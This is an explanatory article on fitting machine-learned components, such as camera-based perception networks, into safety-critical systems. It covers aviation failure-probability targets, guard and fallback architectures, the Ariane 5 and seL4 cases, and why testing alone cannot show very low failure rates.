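# Trusted components and hybrid safety architectures: building machine-learned parts into conventionally engineered systems

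## How safety-critical systems are certified, and what a learned component changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiation-therapy machines, train protection and power-grid control. Law or industry standards usually require the makers of such a system to show that it is safe enough before anyone relies on it, and certification is the formal acceptance that they have done so. Certification methods developed over several decades on the assumption, which engineers seldom had to state, that the people who build a part can write down what it must do and then demonstrate that it does it.

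The behaviour of a learned component comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by an engineer, and what anyone knows of its quality comes mainly from tests. Such components already help cars recognise pedestrians, and engineers are trying them in medical imaging, avionics, robots and power grids. Conventional methods have set a demanding standard for them to meet. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone taking one flight a day would travel for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (October 2025), a US National Academies study of practice up to the end of 2024, gives this illustration.

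### The conventional process

The National Academies define risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk. The tolerable level depends on context. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would, and the level for a passenger aircraft differs from the level for the same aircraft in military service.

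Engineers building a driverless cart to move pallets through a warehouse where people also walk begin with hazard analysis. They list the ways the cart could hurt someone and trace each to possible causes, such as a worn brake, a blocked sensor or a software mistake. In the risk assessment that follows, they estimate how often people cross the cart's path and how badly a loaded cart would hurt them at full speed. They use these estimates to rank the hazards, then choose a mitigation for each, such as a speed limit and a second brake. They turn the mitigations into safety requirements precise enough to check, for instance that the cart must stop within 1.4 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second. They then design and build the cart before verifying and validating it. Once it is in service, they maintain and monitor it so that they can detect a slow loss of braking force before anyone is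 hurt. They document each step as they go, and in some fields a regulator must certify the result.

Engineers verify a system by showing that it meets its stated requirements, whether by proof, analysis, review or test. They validate it by showing that it is fit for its purpose, which includes showing that the requirements were the right ones. For example, engineers can verify on a test track that the cart stops within 1.4 metres. If workers in the warehouse step out from blind corners one metre ahead of the cart, it can meet that requirement and still hit them. Further verification would not find this mistake, because the requirement itself is wrong.

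Engineers usually draw this process as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements for the whole system to the design of its parts, implementation is at the bottom, and the right arm goes back up through verification and validation. The aim is to catch mistakes early, because a wrong requirement costs far less to fix on paper than in a finished product. Aviation follows the same pattern. Engineers first classify what could go wrong with each function of the aeroplane, then do the same for each system and analyse the proposed designs. On the right arm, they assess the finished systems and then the whole aeroplane. They rely on two kinds of analysis. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the failure of a single part and traces its consequences, while fault tree analysis starts with a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In many industries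 the results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Where the target of $10^{-9}$ comes from

The more serious a failure would be, the less probable it must be. The table condenses the scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes acceptable ways to show that a large aeroplane's systems are safe.

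| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | around $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | around $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | around $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | around $10^{-9}$ or less |

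A failure condition is a state that affects the aeroplane or the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults caused it. Its average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect it to occur over the operating life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If a fleet has 1,000 aeroplanes and each flies 90,000 hours, a condition with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour has 0.09 expected occurrences over the fleet's 90 million hours. The FAA calls such a condition "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it ever to occur on any aeroplane of the type.

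The number itself came from some rough division. In the 1960s, during the certification of Concorde, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them stemmed from the design of aircraft systems. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this turned out to be impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

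$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values, with conditions that people tend to omit when they quote the number. The number is not a goal or a forecast for the accident rate. A design in which a single failure can bring the aeroplane down is unacceptable, however rare that failure may be. A calculated $10^{-9}$ is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

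The target also applies to the failure condition, not to any single part. One of the FAA's worked examples pairs a part that fails about once in 100,000 hours with a second part that fails about once in a million hours and whose failure can stay hidden for ten hours. The probability that the first fails during a 2.5-hour flight is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the probability that the second fails within its ten hours is $10^{-5}$. The probability of both is $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ per flight, or $10^{-10}$ per flight hour, far lower than either part's failure rate alone. Conventional engineers therefore already build very reliable systems from much less reliable parts. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent, which the engineers have to establish separately.

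Failure-rate calculations suit software poorly because software does not wear out; it fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. Complex equipment has too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are more severe. Confidence in flight software therefore depends heavily on requirements that people can read and trace through to the code, and much less on a measured failure rate.

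Many industries express the demand on a safety function as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The scale usually runs from SIL 1, the least critical, to SIL 4, where failure could be catastrophic. The National Academies suggest traffic lights at a junction as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as one of SIL 4. A higher level typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on how engineers may design and operate the system.

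### Learned components and where they sit

Many learned components are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm tunes those numbers to reduce the network's errors on example data. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as the boxes a person has drawn around every pedestrian in an image. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries actions, collects rewards, and produces a control law, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

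Perception is an obvious place for a learned component, since nobody has managed to write good rules for spotting a pedestrian in a camera image. A typical self-driving architecture reproduced by the National Academies has eight computer-vision components in its perception subsystem. Planning then chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can build planning and control by conventional methods, by learning, or by a mixture.

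Learned components can also detect unfamiliar conditions. A novelty detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. An operating-domain detector checks whether the system is still within the conditions it is meant to work in. A car approved to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, could use satellite positioning to identify the road it is on and a camera to check for darkness and fog. If a learned component interprets the camera images, it will sometimes be wrong, and the car may then keep driving itself in conditions it is not approved for.

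Adding a learned camera system that recognises people to the warehouse cart changes several stages of the V. At the top left, engineers cannot define in terms of pixels what a person looks like, so the training examples have to serve largely as the specification. At design review, they can inspect the network's parameters but cannot tell from them which people it will miss, whereas with ordinary code they could trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. Verification then depends mostly on testing, which in practice cannot confirm failure rates as low as the targets above.

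Validation gets harder too, because a network can score well for bad reasons. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Training also tends to achieve a low average error by tolerating more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. This happens when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital with a different mix of patients. Deliberate interference can also cause errors. One well-known network classified a school bus as an ostrich after a change to the image that was too small for a human to notice.

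A learned component changes even in-service monitoring. A system that works among people and traffic will keep encountering things that were not in its training data, so its engineers need a standing process to detect them, collect data on them, retrain the component and verify it again. Engineers following the conventional process maintain and update systems, but they do not expect to keep changing a part's design in response to changes in the world.

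### Ninety-seven percent against one in a billion

The National Academies compare the best computer-vision algorithm, which correctly classifies 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet (a benchmark of labeled photographs), with safety-critical systems, which commonly have to achieve an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or 99.9999999 percent accuracy. Existing learning methods cannot close that gap alone, so the system as a whole must reach an error rate that its learned parts cannot. Engineers might add radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to compensate when the camera fails. Or they might build a component that reports how uncertain it is about each input, and let the system rely on its answer only when the uncertainty is low.

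The conclusion seems right, but the comparison is less exact than it looks. The 97.0 percent comes from Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019) and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. On a single guess, the same network scored 84.3 percent. A brake cannot act on five guesses, so the relevant error rate is closer to 16 percent than 3. However, the 2019 result was not an upper limit even then, because Tan and Le excluded combinations of several networks and models pretrained on billions of outside photographs from their comparison. Also, not every ImageNet error is dangerous. Confusing two breeds of dog lowers the score but makes no difference to a brake.

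There is a deeper problem with the units. An accuracy of 97 percent is a share of images, while the aviation target is a rate per hour. A rough conversion is

$$\lambda = n \times p \times c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of catastrophic failures per hour, $n$ the number of decisions the component makes per hour, $p$ the share of them that are wrong, and $c$ the fraction of wrong decisions that end in catastrophe once the rest of the system has done what it can. Suppose the cart's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network gets 3 percent of them wrong. That makes 1,080 wrong images an hour. To stay at $10^{-9}$, no more than about one wrong image in a trillion could lead to a catastrophe.

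Images a tenth of a second apart are hardly separate decisions, so a 3 percent error rate per image does not determine how often the cart misses a person. Say the cart meets 100 people an hour and sees each of them in 50 successive images. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing a given person in all 50 would be $0.03^{50}$, or about $10^{-76}$. If the network instead misses the same people in every image, perhaps because they are crouching or wearing a dark coat, the cart misses three people an hour. A real system lies somewhere in between, and ImageNet cannot be used to find out where, because its photographs are unrelated to one another.

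To turn an error share into an hourly rate, an engineer has to know how many decisions the component makes in an hour and how its errors cluster in time. The engineer also needs the error share on the inputs the system will meet in operation, which may be far from the share on a benchmark. The last factor is $c$, which depends on the situation and on everything around the component, and hardly at all on the component itself. Safety engineers can do more about $c$ than about any other factor.

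A hybrid architecture works largely on $c$. It combines learned components with conventionally engineered ones so that engineers can argue that the whole is safe. In the warehouse, the learned camera system recognises people, pallets and doorways, and proposes a route and a speed. Separately, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, whatever that object may be, and a few lines of ordinary code work out how much room the cart needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs

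$$2 \times 0.2 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1.4 \text{ metres.}$$

When the nearest object comes within that distance plus a margin, the code cuts the drive and applies the brakes, regardless of what the camera system proposes. Even if the network mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, the cart stops, because the scanner only has to detect that something is there. For objects straight ahead, the safety argument now depends on the scanner, the short program and the brakes, all of which engineers can specify and verify by conventional methods. These parts still don't protect a worker who steps out from a blind corner one metre in front of the cart. That case requires the cart to take corners more slowly, and it requires the engineers to have identified the hazard in their analysis.

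## What makes a component trusted

The safety argument for the warehouse cart relies on the laser scanner, the stopping-distance program and the brakes, but not on the camera network. Engineers call the parts that an argument relies on "trusted", but the word comes from two fields that define it differently. Software engineers use it for a part with good evidence of quality, while security engineers use it for a part whose failure can do damage, whatever the evidence about it.

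### Evidence of quality and power to do harm

Bertrand Meyer's *Towards Trusted Components* (2004) gives the software-engineering definition of a trusted component: "a reusable software element accompanied by a guarantee of quality". A component, for Meyer, is a program element that other programs can use, with an official description complete enough for their programmers to work from. The guarantee therefore has to hold for programmers the component's author may not know.

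Meyer (2003) argues in *The Grand Challenge of Trusted Components* that extreme care is seldom worth its cost in a single application but can be worth it in a component that many programs share. He therefore starts with reusable parts and describes two routes to trusting them. On the "low road", engineers qualify an existing component, often a commercial product. His checklist includes the producer's reputation, attested use elsewhere, published evaluations, extensive tests, and a statement of what the component requires and delivers. On the "high road", engineers prove a component correct. They need the source code to do this, and Meyer concedes that in practice they have to write the component themselves.

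A learned component can meet some of the low road's criteria, since it can have a reputable maker, a history of use and a large set of test results. It falls short when it has to state what it delivers, because it has training examples in place of a specification. The lack of a specification also rules out the high road, because there is nothing for a proof to establish.

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Ross Anderson (2020) adopts these definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in *What Is Security Engineering?* He gives the example of an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet, who is trusted but not trustworthy. Safety engineers call the counterpart of a trusted component a critical component, one whose failure could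 lead to an accident. In a draft text on computer security, Schneider (2007) requires a trustworthy system not only to behave well but also to come with a compelling basis for believing that it will. Without that basis, a designer can't know whether to rely on a component, even if it never fails.

In the security sense, an engineer can tell which parts are trusted by looking at the design. If the camera network alone decides when the cart brakes, the network is trusted, even if everyone on the project doubts it. The engineer can remove this mismatch between reliance and confidence by getting better evidence about the network or by changing the design so that its failure no longer hurts anyone. A safety argument needs both ideas, so here a trusted component means a part that the argument relies on and that has a stated guarantee under stated conditions.

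### The software that worked on Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it worked.

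One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a hold in the last seconds of the countdown would not force the crew to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it anyway, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked. In flight, the routine converted a floating-point number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer. The largest such integer is 32,767, and on Ariane 5's trajectory the horizontal bias exceeded it. The software detected the error, reported a failure and shut down the processor, as its specification required. The standby unit ran identical software and failed the same way at almost the same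 moment.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the processor's load below 80 percent and because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, point out that the reasoning was right for Ariane 4's trajectory. They blame the way the software was reused, because the limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. Their remedy is a precondition, a line in the code that specifies what the input must satisfy, and they expect that any competent team would then have checked it against Ariane 5.

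That seems a little optimistic. According to the Inquiry Board, the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a reviewer who read the precondition would have had no figure to compare it with. Checking the precondition during flight would not have helped either, because the unit was specified to shut down on any such error. Still, a visible limit might have prompted someone to ask for the figure. The Board wanted the limits of every mission-critical device to be declared, and it also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

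In the security sense, the unit was trusted on both rockets, because either would have been lost without it, but it was trustworthy only on Ariane 4. On Meyer's checklist it would have scored well for attested use and badly for stating what it required. Relying on its record of use did harm. The project left the real units out of its full flight simulations, and the Board saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated them. Meyer (2006), in *Dependable Software*, separates correctness, which is performing to specification in the cases the specification covers, from robustness, which is the ability to prevent damage in other cases. By those definitions the unit may well have been correct, but it was not robust on Ariane 5's trajectory, which was outside its specification.

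### A proved kernel and its list of assumptions

The seL4 kernel is about as thoroughly verified as any working software. A kernel is the innermost program of an operating system and controls which memory and devices other programs can use. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved, with a computer checking each step, that seL4's C code is consistent with its specification. They assumed that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct.

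Later work extended the proof to the binary code on some platforms, so users there no longer need to trust the compiler or linker, according to the seL4 project. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* says the proofs still assume, among other things, that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions. They therefore don't guarantee how seL4 will behave on an overheating chip.

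The guarantee also depends on which property was proved. Proof that the code matches its specification rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. It doesn't establish that one program cannot learn another's secrets, which requires a separate proof. Researchers at NICTA (2013), an Australian research centre, presented one covering the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. This proof excludes timing channels, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take. It also requires the designer to disable direct memory access, which lets a device such as a camera write to memory without going through the processor. If a designer enabled direct memory access to speed up the camera, the system would lose this guarantee even if the kernel's code stayed the same.

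The seL4 kernel is both trusted and, within these limits, trustworthy. The Ariane unit also had limits, but the seL4 project publishes the kernel's limits, so engineers can check them when building a system around it.

### A good record and a monthly retraining

Suppose the warehouse operator runs 50 carts for 16 hours a day and retrains the camera network every month. The fleet accumulates about 24,000 hours a month. If the network misses no one for a year, the operator has a record of about 288,000 hours without a miss, but all of those hours come from versions older than the one installed this morning.

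With a conventional program, an engineer can compare the new code with the old and work out which requirements an edit affects. Retraining can change every number in a network at once, and the network can get worse at some cases, such as people who are crouching, even as its average score improves. The operator could reasonably credit the record to the retraining process, which has now produced twelve good versions in a row using the same data checks and acceptance tests, but twelve is a small number. If each retraining independently had a 22 percent chance of producing a bad version, twelve good ones in a row would still occur about 5 percent of the time.

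Meyer, Mingins and Schmidt (1998), in *Trusted Components for the software industry*, count rigorous change management as a source of trust, along with proofs, tests, public scrutiny and use in real projects. They also treat trust as a matter of degree. They would trust Microsoft Word with their next paper, but would not bet a year's salary that Word won't crash while they write it. Similarly, the operator's record may justify letting a new version choose routes, but not letting it decide alone when to brake.

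Freezing the network would keep its version fixed, but its surroundings could still change. New uniforms or new lighting would cause distribution shift, a difference between the data the network was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Krogh (2019), in *Building Trusted Systems from Untrusted Components*, discusses the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis's contrast between traditional systems, whose correctness engineers establish at design time, and autonomous systems, whose behaviour evolves and which have to adapt to stay correct. But adapting changes the network, so the record that earned trust in the earlier version no longer covers it.

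So it makes little sense to call a component trusted without naming the property, context and version. For the cart, an engineer might claim that version 7 of the stopping-distance program brakes in time for any object the scanner detects straight ahead, on a dry, level floor, at up to 2 metres per second, with brakes that deliver at least 2 metres per second squared. Ariane 5 changed the context, the monthly retraining changes the version, and treating seL4's correctness proof as protection against timing leaks changes the property.

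### Where a designer can place trust

A designer who can't support such a claim for a learned component can arrange the system so that the safety argument relies on something else. One option is to add a guard, which is a simple, verified component that checks what the learned component proposes and can reject it. Other options are to require several components to agree, or to limit what the learned component can affect.

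Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, compare architectural patterns for combining trusted and untrusted elements in aircraft. They do this by analysing how each pattern distributes safety requirements, rather than by experiment. They express these requirements as development assurance levels, a scale of rigour that runs from E up to A for the most critical functions.

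| Pattern | Where the trust lies | What the trusted element must do |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The learned component | Meet every safety requirement of the function |
| Active-monitor | A guard | Recognise wrong outputs and block them or mark them invalid |
| Backup | The learned component's self-test, and a backup | Detect the component's own failures; take over when it withdraws |
| Run-time assurance | A guard, a switch and a fallback controller | Detect every unsafe condition and keep the system safe afterwards |
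| Value overriding | An uncertainty estimate and a worst-case value | Show high uncertainty when the learned value is wrong; be safe to use instead |
| Function modification | A verified correction step | Correct a known kind of error in the output |
| Input partitioning | Every channel, and the selector between them | Be correct on the assigned inputs; choose the right channel |

In the single-channel pattern, the learned component inherits all the safety requirements. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine its failure rate or demonstrate its assurance, and they consider the pattern plausible only where those requirements are minimal.

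Input partitioning is less safe than it looks. In an aircraft collision-avoidance system designed by Damour and colleagues in 2021, neural networks handle most inputs and a conventional lookup table handles the regions where the networks are known to perform poorly. Only one channel produces the answer for any given input, so the networks still need full assurance for their share. Because the lookup table must also be a complete and correct version of the function, the networks add little to safety, and their benefit is that they save memory and power.

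The active-monitor pattern reduces the demand on the learned part. Conventional practice might put the guard at level A and the complex function it checks at level C. This works when losing the function matters less than getting a wrong answer from it. The cart can stop, but an aeroplane usually needs something to keep flying it. The backup pattern supplies a replacement but relies on the learned component to detect its own failures, and a network can be wrong with high confidence. Run-time assurance therefore combines a guard with a verified fallback controller, which takes over when the guard rejects the learned component's proposal.

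Even when the guard and the fallback controller are at level A, current aviation practice requires at least level C for the learned function, and designers can claim this reduction from level A only once in a design. The guard must also detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the guard. Isolation can probably protect the guard, but Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can bring a network to level C or detect all of its failures.

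The quality of a learned part still matters when a guard checks it, unless the guard is perfect. Some requirement on the part therefore makes sense, although level C may seem excessive. Suppose a guard misses one unsafe proposal in 100,000. It lets through $10^{-5}$ unsafe proposals per hour if the network makes one an hour, but only $10^{-8}$ per hour if the network makes one every thousand hours.

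The designers of a guard must also decide what it checks. If it checks the network's inputs, they must know which inputs the network handles badly. If it checks only the outputs, they must define a safe output without reference to the situation that produced it. They can add a separate sensor to detect conditions such as fog, provided they know which conditions degrade the network. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are learned components, which brings back the problem the guard was meant to solve.

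Two of the patterns alter the learned component's output instead of refusing it. Groß and colleagues proposed value overriding for cars in 2022. If a network that estimates the grip between tyre and road reports too much uncertainty, the system substitutes a worst-case value. The method depends on the uncertainty estimate, so it fails when the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty. Some versions also accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues think this is unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because aviation rules require safety margins for conditions that nobody foresaw.

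Schuster and colleagues (2022) provide the example of function modification. A network draws a box around each object it detects, and a conventional program enlarges the box. They measure the overlap between the network's box $B$ and the object's true box $T$ as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap T)}{\text{area}(B \cup T)},$$

and prove how much enlargement is enough for the new box to contain the object, given the overlaps obtained in training. The theorem holds only when the overlap is greater than zero. If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no box to enlarge. Even for detected objects, the guarantee carries over to the road only if the network's boxes there are as accurate as they were in training.

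A second detector with different sensors might catch a pedestrian the first one misses. Fenn and colleagues suggest such a pair, with voting to settle disagreements. Trust in the pair then depends on the voting and on the claim that the detectors will not fail together, as Ariane 5's two identical units did.

Limiting what a part can affect requires the least knowledge of the part. If a mechanical limiter holds the cart to 0.5 metres per second, the cart carries a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 metres per second, regardless of which version of the network is installed or what errors it makes. But the cart also takes four times as long to cross the warehouse.

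## What proof shows, what tests show, and why the difference matters to engineers

Engineers can support a trusted component's stated guarantee with proofs, tests or both. A proof covers every input in a stated set, but it applies to a model of the component and its surroundings. A test runs the real component, or something close to it, but covers only the cases tested. Engineers rely mostly on tests for learned components, while much of established certification practice assumes they have evidence beyond tests.

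### Two ways to check a stopping program

An engineer can prove that, at every speed from 0 to 2 metres per second, the warehouse cart's program brakes before the nearest object is closer than the distance the cart needs to stop. Nobody could try every combination of speed and distance, but the proof covers them all, including any single speed at which a rounding error might have released the brakes. It also rests on assumptions, one of which is that the brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared. If they manage only 1.5 on a wet floor, the cart needs

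$$2 \times 0.2 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 1.73 \text{ metres}$$

instead of 1.4. The proof contains no mistake, yet unless the safety margin is at least 33 centimetres the cart can hit someone.

Twenty test runs on the wet floor would probably expose the bad assumption, but not a rounding error at one particular speed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. In other kinds of engineering, designers allow for this mismatch by adding a margin, such as a thicker beam, which works because load is a continuous quantity and a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Software usually has no such quantity, so a program that passes a demanding test can still fail an easier one.

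A safety property has the form "for every input, nothing bad happens". As Sifakis (2023) explains in *Testing System Intelligence*, one counterexample refutes such a property, but successful tests can't establish it unless they cover every input. The value of successful tests therefore depends on how testers chose the cases. For a flight controller, testers can use a mathematical model to choose cases, and Sifakis counts the result as conclusive. Nobody has such a model of how a population responds to a vaccine, but statisticians know how to draw a representative sample of people. For an image classifier, Sifakis leaves open what successful tests show, because testers have neither a usable model nor an established way to draw a representative sample of images.

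### How long a system must run without failing

Suppose that testers can draw a representative sample, and that the system fails in any given hour with probability $p$, independently of other hours. It then gets through $n$ hours without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the failure probability is below $p$, testers need a run so long that a system as bad as $p$ would survive it with probability at most $1-C$:

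$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Since $\ln(0.05)$ is close to $-3$, testers need about $3/p$ hours for 95 percent confidence. This confidence level means that a system with a failure probability of $p$ or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

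Testing can support modest claims. To claim that the cart's camera network misses at most one person in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. These must be separate, because fifty successive images of one person amount to little more than one trial. To claim a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, however, testers need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one unit running continuously about 342,000 years. The fleet of 50 carts, which runs 288,000 hours a year, would need more than 10,000 years. If the system fails once during testing, the same claim requires about $4.7/p$ hours, where $p$ is the claimed failure rate per hour.

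Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for NASA in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour, they calculated that testers should expect to wait $10^{10}$ hours for a single failure. That is 1,141,550 years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

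Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement so far as testers find and fix faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive bugs. A control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. By extrapolation, testers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

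The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system that receives one input a minute would take 19 to 66 years, even at 1,000 times operating speed. Flight controls handle ten inputs a second or more, so there is much less idle time to skip. Each answer must also be checked, which can take longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free run implies about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of at least $t$ more is

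$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

With $t = t_0$ this is one half, so a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has only even odds of doing so again. After a year without failure, the cart fleet would have a 50 percent chance of another such year and about a 9 percent chance of ten more. The belief about the failure rate that produces this formula also puts 95 percent probability on the rate being below $3/t_0$, which matches the classical bound.

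### Miles on the road

The targets for cars are easier. In 2013, American drivers had roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles per hour is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, some 270 times the aviation figure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock still concluded that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing a rate of 1.09 with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which matches the $3/p$ formula. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

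At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Driverless fleets have since driven far more, and the formula gives the strongest claim about deaths that any given mileage can support.

| Miles without a death | Highest death rate not ruled out at 95 percent confidence, per 100 million miles | Multiple of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
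| 1.3 million | 230 | 211 |
| 10 million | 30 | 27 |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 275 million | 1.09 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A fleet with 100 million miles and no deaths could therefore still be nearly three times as deadly as human drivers. Its operator could estimate the rates of more common events much more precisely. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence takes about 96 events, because $1.96/\sqrt{96} = 0.2$. If human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash once every 500,000 miles, a fleet with the same rate would have about 96 in 48 million miles. Estimating the death rate with the same precision, if it matches that of human drivers, requires 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take their hundred cars 400 years.

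A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, questioned the assumption of only a hundred cars. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but those would be customers' cars on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could demonstrate before release.

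A record of tens of millions of miles can support claims about common crashes, but claims about deaths need at least hundreds of millions of miles. Both kinds of claim cover only the cities, weather and speeds in the fleet's driving record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

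### Why relying on tests disrupts practice

The numbers alone would be a problem for any complex software, learned or not. Learned components also lack several things that engineers normally use to infer more from a test.

When conventional flight software fails a test, engineers can trace the requirement to the lines of code that implement it. With an image-processing neural network, they can still match the test to a requirement, but they can't trace that requirement to specific parts of the network, because each parameter contributes a little to the output for almost every image.

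Structural coverage also stops being informative for machine-learned components. Under DO-178C, the standard that most makers of flight software follow, testers measure how much of the code their requirement-based tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take each decision both ways, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If a line never runs, the testers have missed a case or the line does something that no requirement calls for.

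A neural network runs as a short program that multiplies the input by a long list of stored numbers and adds up the results, in much the same order for every image. One photograph of an empty corridor can therefore execute every statement, giving testers full statement coverage before they have tested the network on an image of a person. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) see no clear way to define a counterpart to code coverage for autonomous systems, partly because nobody has a complete list of requirements and scenarios to cover.

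Testers of conventional software also save effort by sorting inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then trying one or two from each class. Sifakis observes that this fails for networks when a tiny change to an image can make their answer wrong. The original and altered images look the same to the human judging the answers, so they belong to the same class, but the network gets only one of them right. Testers also can't concentrate on the hardest cases and assume that a system that passes them will handle easier ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) cites simulations in which systems that had handled a difficult traffic scene sometimes failed after the experimenters removed vehicles or spaced them farther apart.

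After a network is retrained, much of the evidence from its earlier use no longer applies. With monthly retraining, each version of the warehouse network gets only about 24,000 hours of use. Even with no misses, that supports a claim of only about one miss in 8,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with repairs to ordinary software. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Carmakers already update critical software over the air, which Sifakis and Harel describe as contrary to standard engineering practice.

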